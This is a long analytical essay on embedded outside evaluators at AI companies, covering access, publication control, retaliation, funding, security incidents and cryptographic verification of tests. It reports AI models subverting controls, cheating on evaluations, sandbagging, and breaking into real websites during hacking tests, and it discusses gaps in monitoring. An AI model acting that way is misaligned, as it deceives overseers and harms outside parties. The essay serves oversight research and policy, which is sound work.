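Krell would rather have the arrangement than not. He wants people to treat it as a pilot and to judge Anthropic by whether the number of embedded evaluators grows as its models become more capable. That seems right, because six people can test particular claims and report what they could not access, but they cannot certify the whole company. A pilot can also show which systems an evaluator needs, something no company had established before.

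### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's four contracts of November 2026 specify in advance most of what the evaluators will examine. The terms in the table come mainly from the company's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful actions.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff |
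| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
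| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's role partly fills the gap left by the August investigation. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that this is narrower than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment.

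Apollo Research's planned work comes closest to a direct check of safety claims. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four statements: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each statement is specific enough to turn out false. Experiments can help test the first two, but checking the third requires records of everything the models did. An evaluator who sees only agreed periods cannot rule out an attempt at another time.

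Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly what it couldn't assess. With a mid-November start, its four months would end around March 2027.

Goodfire had unusually deep access, but its role is harder to count as an outside check. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire showed some independence by refusing, though it is still awkward for it to assess a possible buyer.

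Critics have focused on whom the evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to speak with employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This seriously limits a small team, because talking to staff is the most likely way to hear about a rare incident. Employees are unlikely to share a worry if the company has to know about the conversation first.

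OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. These are reasonable answers for a first attempt, but Altman had publicly pledged employee-like access. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the company later dismissed him and two other safety researchers. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

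Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027 and expected to last about eight weeks, may come close because it would include how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### A test that hid each side's secrets

Brundage's institute, AVERI, tried a different approach with Google in the summer of 2026. Its evaluators, who did not join the company or see the model's internals, wanted to test a closed model without showing their questions to its developer. Testing through a developer's API gives the developer every question in readable form. Sending the weights to the evaluator would avoid this, but developers almost never agree to it.

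AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. According to MINT Research, both sides first approved the code that would run. Google then loaded the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI loaded encrypted questions from an unused part of a standard safety test. The hardware produced a certificate showing which code was running. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which it graded itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

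The code was the difficult part because Google's software for running the model also contains trade secrets. The design split the code into small pieces and let Google hide some of them, as long as the hidden pieces could call only approved functions that had no network access. AVERI could then approve the hidden pieces without reading them, because it knew they could not send the questions out.

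The pilot did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code remained outside the scheme, so AVERI could not inspect it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement. Google's own services also signed and verified the certificate, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The encryption should add less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which may become cheaper with practice.

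Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model that the public could already use, and it fitted on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips, and the project has not yet shown that the method works at that scale. Even if it does, an evaluator would see only questions and answers. The method would suit tests with secret questions, for example on cyberattacks, but it would not have helped anyone find out how OpenAI's agents learned to cheat.

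AVERI took no payment from Google. It gave the company a confidential report on the results, and the partners published the method without a safety score for the model.

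## Who controls what evaluators may publish?

An evaluator may find from a company's records that one of its safety claims is false. If her contract forbids her to report this, the company can still fix the fault, but the public won't learn that the claim was false.

A company that can hold back reports can also make the published ones misleading. Suppose a claim is false, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the fault and reporting that the claim holds. The company commissions five evaluations and plans to publish only a favourable one. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one report is favourable is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Readers would then see only a report that was honest but wrong. A favourable report is much better evidence when the evaluator was free to publish an unfavourable one.

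Developers can influence a report in several ways, most of which take effect before anyone writes it. The developer chooses the evaluator, and can pick one that lacks experience or is unlikely to make trouble. It also negotiates the scope, so the most awkward question may never come up, as happened with the training behind the Hugging Face attack. A confidentiality clause limits which facts the evaluator may repeat. Once a draft exists, the developer can block the whole report if it has a right of approval, or remove passages if it has a right of redaction. Even without such clauses, payment and the hope of future access can make an evaluator more cautious.

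Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, and that METR approved the final text. METR is therefore responsible for every sentence, but even this mild right of review means readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026), both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By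 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Reuters also saw a contract between an AI company and a firm that evaluates its models. Some of these contracts already include language that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information in a report without the company's consent. Technology companies typically impose such terms on the firms they work with, but most of those firms can do their jobs without publishing anything. The clause restricts an evaluator more or less depending on how "confidential" is defined. The definition in OpenAI's published contract excerpts covers whatever an evaluator learns from using an unreleased model. With a definition that broad, the clause gives the company nearly a veto over the findings.

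Anthropic told Reuters that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that when it has worked with evaluators before, they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

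Neither reply directly contradicts the Reuters account. Anthropic objected to a description of *all* its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the *full* text, which does not rule out control over parts of it. The account relies on unnamed people, who may have had a stake in the talks. But it is consistent with Anthropic's announcement on 15 October, in which the company gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept a right of approval over evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers.

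Anthropic's case for approving what new evaluators publish is fairly weak. A new firm might disclose a secret by mistake, but Anthropic could prevent that with a right to redact. The firm might also misunderstand how a model works, but a right to comment would let Anthropic point out the error. Approval also lets Anthropic stop a report that is accurate and contains no secrets.

### When the secret is also the evidence

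In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Suppose a developer claims that its staff can rely on a model's chain of thought to catch bad intentions. To check this, an evaluator needs to know whether training ever rewarded the model for more innocent-looking reasoning. The answer is in the details of the training method, which competitors would also like to see. If the developer redacts those details, readers get the evaluator's conclusion without the main reason for it. A person with knowledge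 of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

The companies also fear that evaluators' staff will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would make it harder for staff to speak candidly. The ban would make an evaluator more dependent on one developer and make it harder to compare developers.

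Anthropic and METR use a less restrictive arrangement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six embedded evaluators are separated from their colleagues, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This lets METR as a whole continue to assess several companies, but fewer of its own experts can check the team's reasoning.

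Anthropic still generally withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. But it says it usually tries to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception is valuable, though Anthropic decides when it applies.

### The evaluators' conditions

Evaluators published their own terms during these talks. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of 18 September, sets out five conditions for all the leading developers. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, deals only with the risk that scheming models escape their developers' control, and proposes assessments that verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. METR published its proposals on 14 October, the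 day before Anthropic announced METR's access.

The last column of the table shows what two evaluators have obtained in practice.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo Research | METR | Agreed by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | That of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders | Equivalent to an employee's | Ideally, the code and infrastructure of an employee who studies similar questions | METR at Anthropic: roughly that of its risk assessment teams. Apollo at OpenAI: selected models and records |
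| Publication | Findings and evidence, under the evaluator's full editorial control | Public reports on specific claims | Timely publication of assessments | METR at Anthropic: no veto on findings. Apollo at OpenAI: two public reports |
| Openness about limits | Methods, access and broader terms | Conditions and limits of the work | Limits on access, and redactions | Both evaluators can comment publicly on redactions |

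The three sets of conditions largely agree and differ mainly in detail. The AI Evaluator Forum gives the most detail on redaction. It would allow a company to redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit is important because a company could otherwise delay a report until the model was obsolete. But the list includes intellectual property, so a company could still redact secrets that are also evidence. The letter doesn't name anyone who could settle a dispute over whether a passage is a secret.

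The letter also asks for prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board. This would help when an evaluator finds something that needs action but that she can't publish yet. The letter calls for evaluators to be free to explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees. Readers could learn a good deal from these disagreements when most of the evidence is private.

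The letter cites AEF-1, a standard that defines a set of terms for evaluations, as an example of how to standardise these conditions, and lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. With standard terms, each evaluator would not have to negotiate alone with a much larger company, and readers would not have to work out what each contract allowed. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can give its four assessors different terms, with very different amounts of time and access.

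METR (2026) gives its Frontier Risk Report as an example of early adoption and says the participating companies had no editorial control over it. But an evaluator's control over the text is of limited use to the public if companies can leave the project silently, as they could in this case.

A fixed schedule would make a withheld report easier to notice. GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for evaluators to escalate a concern. If people expect a report in March and none appears, they can ask why, whereas an unannounced one-off evaluation can disappear without raising questions.

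Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little, even with freedom to publish, if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### What Apollo accepted from OpenAI

Under its November contract with OpenAI, Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion.

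Under the disclosure terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, Apollo might report that it found no attempt at subversion during internal use, and add that OpenAI removed the description of which records Apollo had searched. Readers would then know to give the finding less weight. If Apollo couldn't add that explanation, its conclusion would look better supported than it was.

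The terms for information from employees are much worse. Apollo cannot publish anything based on discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction has some justification, because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, but Apollo could deal with that by describing the account as unconfirmed. Under these terms, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to endorse an employee's criticism of OpenAI, and the request could reveal who made the criticism.

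### Staff who talk to evaluators

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them publicly linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

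The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a similar account from Korbak. He wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

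OpenAI denies these allegations and said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI, which generally keeps employment matters private, has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

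Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors that signed contracts in November. The letter's warning of a chilling effect on former colleagues is harder to reject, because it doesn't depend on whose account is true. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

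The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for evaluators to be protected against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, but does not mention the employees who help them. METR's October proposals include private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. These would give employees some protection, and a written rule on what they may tell an approved evaluator would give more. Such a rule would also help developers, who could discipline employees for real leaks without appearing to punish cooperation.

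### Money and future access

Under the Forum's letter, a developer may pay its evaluators, but the Forum asks that payment never depend on the findings, that the developer not own or govern the evaluator, and that the two have no other significant commercial business. Anthropic similarly says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

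Accenture could pass part of Anthropic's test, because a large consultancy does not depend on Anthropic for its survival. But a harsh report could damage the joint business group Accenture runs with Anthropic, so Accenture has a reason to be gentle even if nobody at Anthropic asks. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Accenture's AI business, Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Anthropic's right to approve reports from new evaluators probably covers Faculty's. If it does, readers would have to trust a report that Anthropic had both paid for and approved.

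Specialist evaluators have fewer business ties of this kind. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to lose a developer's free credits.

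Evaluators can't easily replace the access a developer gives them. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research said that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, beyond these changes, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

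This is good evidence that the wish for future access affects what evaluators write, because the evaluators said so. This could happen without OpenAI threatening anyone. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who signed the Forum's letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone makes this explicit. The caution may be reasonable, since a report that offended every developer could leave nobody able to investigate the next incident, but readers still get a milder report and can't tell how much milder it is.

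*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. Leading companies would instead contribute to a common fund, for example 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. The proposal also includes eligibility rules, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

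Koivula and Tlaie's main example of what can go wrong is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite financial auditing research that found such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. The comparison fits Accenture's position better than METR's. Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient, and METR's $71 million doesn't refute this, because donors may give much less to a smaller or newer evaluator.

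Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation would make an evaluator less anxious to please one developer, but some expertise would be lost, since a new team has to learn how a company trains and monitors its models before it can find much.

The fund would still get most of its money from the developers, although a single company would find it harder to punish one assessor by withholding its contribution. A bigger gap in the plan is that the fund cannot grant access to a company's models and records, though Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have enough of it. If a developer can turn away the assessor the fund selects, or refuse to have it back, the assessor still has a reason to write cautiously.

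## Why do developers hold back access, and can it be given safely?

Developers set most limits on access because they worry that an evaluator could steal a model, pass its secrets to a rival, misuse a version without safeguards, cause harm during a test, or take up too much staff time. All five worries have some basis, but much of the evidence comes from insiders, ordinary customers and the developers' own tests, not from outside evaluators.

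### Theft and leaks to rivals

The closest case to theft through an evaluator's access dates from February 2023, when Meta sent LLaMA, a new language model, to approved outside researchers. Someone posted the complete weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Because the researchers held their own copies, the leak is a good argument against sending evaluators the weights, but a weak one against letting them test a model on the developer's servers.

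Their other examples of theft did not involve evaluators. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to OpenAI's models to build its own model, a technique called distillation. Any customer with an API account can attempt this. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

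Methods are harder to protect than weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who sees log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. They also warn that evaluators who work for several developers might pass on know-how without meaning to, but don't claim this is known to have happened. The worry is still reasonable, because security systems can't remove what evaluators remember from their work.

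### Misuse and evaluators' own security

A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. It seems more likely that a criminal would steal an honest evaluator's access, and METR (2026) describes two incidents of its own that came close to this.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's app silently switched off the login, and an attacker got one of the agents to reveal its API key. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many error messages. No bill or spending limit alerted METR either, because the developer had given it the credits for free and offered no way to cap spending on such a key.

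In May, hackers who may have wanted access to the most advanced models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally left open a route to unpublished evaluation data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any private data. METR had already taken the route offline once and restored it a few days later without noticing the problem.

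METR sorts its information into four categories, from published results to a developer's most sensitive secrets. It keeps two of them behind internal barriers: data and keys for unreleased or unsafeguarded models, and business secrets such as training methods. The barriers worked in March, when the thief got only models that anyone could buy because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. They partly failed in May because someone had put sensitive model outputs into a database meant for ordinary ones.

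METR investigated itself with the help of a security consultancy, and it made minor wording changes to its account after several AI companies read a draft. It still deserves credit for publishing the account, and it has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. The incidents support strict limits on where keys and outputs may go, but they are much weaker evidence for withholding the models, since no attacker is known to have reached a model that was not already public.

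### Harm during tests

In summer 2026, models that outside organisations were testing acted against real systems on the internet. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases in August. In one, UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access during a hacking exercise but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. In the other, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, had meant to keep its exercise offline, but a set-up mistake left it connected and a model broke into a real website. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular for a similar break-in by one of Meta's models.

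These cases are the best evidence for caution, because they affected people who had nothing to do with the tests. But developers' own tests carry the same risk. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation that OpenAI ran without its usual classifiers, in an environment it called highly isolated. Better containment would reduce the risk from both internal and outside tests, whereas turning outside testers away would leave the risk from internal tests in place.

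OpenAI responded by promising to review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review also covers isolation, credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how testers report incidents. The August post did not include finished rules. OpenAI has since let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, so the incidents did not end such access.

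### Staff time

Giving access safely takes work, and Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may lack staff who know how to set up the protections, or that those staff may be busy. Some tests are also expensive to repeat, as OpenAI argued about its fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss.

But small projects can be very useful. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found a number of vulnerabilities. These figures don't include the companies' own staff hours, which Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing by appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and by using standard terms. A company can reasonably limit how many evaluators it hosts at once to save staff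 time, but that is a poor reason to host none.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, propose an Access–Risk Matrix for examining a particular request. It has a row for each type of access, such as asking a model questions or changing its internals, and a column for each security risk. The rating is high if the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it, medium if the access clearly helps but is not the main route, and low if it contributes little or only indirectly.

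An evaluator's request to fine-tune a helpful-only model, for example, belongs in the row for writing to a model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest. The ratings in the table are theirs, and the controls come from their list of mitigations.

| Risk | Rating | What could go wrong | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Someone copies weights that no longer refuse | An environment that exports nothing |
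| Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Not applicable | – | – |
| Manipulation of the model | High | Training data plants a backdoor | No separate entry |
| Bypass of safeguards | High | Fine-tuning removes the model's refusals | Isolated fine-tuning; a time limit |
| Weaponisation | High | Someone uses the model in a real attack | Vetting; access that depends on clearance |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | Staff leave dangerous outputs unprotected | Security training; secure handling |
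| Stolen credentials | Medium | A thief uses the evaluator's key | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions |
| Access that outlasts the test | High | An old account still works | Automatic expiry |

Two of the four high ratings are weak grounds for refusing access here. The developer has already removed the model's refusals, so fine-tuning adds less to the risk of a bypass than it would with an ordinary model. A backdoor is dangerous only if someone uses the altered model, and the developer can keep that copy separate and delete it after the test. The other two high-rated risks, weaponisation and lingering access, remain serious. The medium rating for stolen credentials seems too low for this request, because a thief who had METR's key went undetected for weeks.

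A developer could reasonably approve the request if the evaluator worked on an isolated copy, with a hardware key, a spending cap and an account that expired on the last day of the evaluation. The case for doing so is strong because fine-tuning exposed a hidden ability in the sandbagging game that no other method revealed.

The matrix is not enough to make that decision. It rates how much the access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is, and it omits the risk of releasing a model that nobody has tested properly. It also puts a limited fine-tuning service in the same row as full control over the weights. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Although Google funded the work and developers took part in the workshops behind it, Hurel and colleagues urge that security concerns should not impede safety-critical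 evaluation.

### Working at the company or through an interface

Developers can reduce the risks in four main ways. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises, or send their experiments to an interface that runs them where the weights are stored. Trusted hardware can certify which model and test produced a result. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model.

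| Method | What it establishes | What people must still trust | Cost | Use on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company premises | What the evaluators saw | That the company showed them everything relevant | Staff, supervision and office space | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Controlled interface | How the model responds to the experiments | That the server ran the right model and returned the true results | Building and maintaining the interface | Routine for questions and answers; no known pilot for internals by January 2026 |
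| Trusted hardware | Which model and test produced a score | The chip maker and the security of the chip | Under 5% extra in Google's pilot; about 48 times the price of a GPU in an early prototype | A pilot on a small Gemini model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That an answer came from fixed weights | That the proved version behaves like the model people use | Roughly 70 to 90 times ordinary processing time | None reported on a closed model |

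On-site work keeps files inside the company. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that are routine in other industries, including document rooms, escorts, visitor screening, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. On-site work also suits questions that nobody could write in advance, such as those about missing data that arose during the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the researchers took no payment for that assessment and that OpenAI could redact non-public information.

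A controlled interface lets evaluators work remotely. An evaluator might use it to fine-tune a model on 200 examples, run a test, and record the activations. The developer's server runs these jobs, logs them, and returns only the results the evaluator is allowed to see.

A limit on the size of those results protects the weights well against theft. A model with 400 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 400 gigabytes. If the interface releases at most 100 megabytes a day, an evaluator using all of it to steal weights would need 4,000 days, or about 11 years, to copy the model. The limit protects secrets about methods much less, because a secret such as the size of one layer is a single number. To protect such secrets, developers could restrict or round log-probabilities, but an evaluator looking for rare answers would then lose some of the precision she needs.

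### Hardware that certifies a test

An evaluator using a developer's interface can't be sure which model is behind it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with a secure enclave, the kind of protected computing environment that AVERI and Google used in their pilot. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
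2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave calculates a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It runs the test and produces one overall result.
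5. The chip signs a second statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions. The enclave publishes this in a public log.

As in the Google pilot, neither side sees the other's secrets. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave, each answer can come with a certificate that lets the customer check that it came from the model in the log. The certificates would show that the public model is the one an evaluator tested, which statistical tests of a public API cannot do.

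Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in Amazon's enclaves. The enclaves had no graphics chips (GPUs), so the model ran on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors outside the enclave compared with a GPU. The researchers expected an overhead as small as five times on GPUs with built-in protection, but such GPUs could not yet work together on one model, which ruled out the largest models.

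The prototype also had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed version of the other, but not that the two behave alike. A gap of several points could easily matter for a claim about dangerous knowledge.

Everyone must also trust the company that makes the hardware. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves trust to the vendor's keys and software, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from its physical behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several vendors' hardware, so that people can choose which certificate to believe. Using several vendors makes it harder to pass off a false result as genuine, but it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking one enclave is enough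 to expose the model and the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A mathematical proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The statement to prove is

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, W the model's weights, r a random seed that the developer did not choose, F the calculation the model performs, and y the answer.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the prompt and records every intermediate number. The proof system turns the rules of the calculation into equations between polynomials and tests these equations at random points that the developer cannot predict.

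Random points work because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the point is chosen at random from a set of N numbers, a false equation passes with probability at most d/N. With a degree of 1,000 and about 2¹²⁴ possible points, that is roughly 1 in 2¹¹⁴. A checker therefore needs neither the weights nor the computing power to run the model. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer also masks the recorded numbers with random ones, so the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

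The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs of inference has been computing time. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one earlier system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for the same system on a model with 7 billion weights. The 2026 paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it produces much larger proofs and reveals only the values along a path through the network.

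Progress since then has been fast. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about six cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, at about 111 tokens a second on one GPU. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours.

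That is practical for a multiple-choice test. FlashProve's default setting also suits such a test, because it proves only the single token that follows each 1,024-token passage. It works poorly for tests of the most worrying abilities. An AI agent trying to break into a network may write millions of tokens, far more than one proof can cover with FlashProve or with Sable, which reaches 16,384 tokens.

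Both systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, rather than the model exactly as companies normally run it. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but ordinary AI calculations involve rounding, and the results can vary with the hardware and with how many requests it handles at once. The whole-number version's first choice of next token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions in Sable and, depending on the text, at 6.8% or 9.4% in FlashProve. Most of these differences are probably harmless, but a different token near the start of an answer could turn a refusal into compliance. A developer could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version to customers, though with some loss of quality.

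Song proposes checking random samples of the original calculation instead. By default, a developer can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. The check may be strict enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it could miss a change to the few words on which a safety claim can depend. Song has run the complete proof only on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

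### A valid proof of a poor test

A certificate or proof can show that a calculation took place as described even if the calculation wasn't worth doing. If a biology test contains only textbook questions, proof of the score doesn't show whether the model can help with weapons. If the model refuses every question, the proof confirms a score of zero, but the model's knowledge remains untested. The proof is also valid if the model sandbags, because its deliberately wrong answers really do come from its weights.

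Schnabl and colleagues' protocol gives a single overall result, which could make such faults harder to notice. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how METR counted cheating. An enclave could have certified any of these estimates, and a reader who saw only the certificate would not have known that the model had cheated, because someone has to read what the model did to discover that.

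The quality of a certified test therefore depends mostly on the first step, when people agree on the questions and scoring. The certificate ensures that nobody has changed the test or swapped the model. That would be useful for a settled test that many developers take. For a new model with unfamiliar behaviour, evaluators need to change their tests as they learn, which they can currently do best at the company or through an interface.

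## What access do governments require or block?

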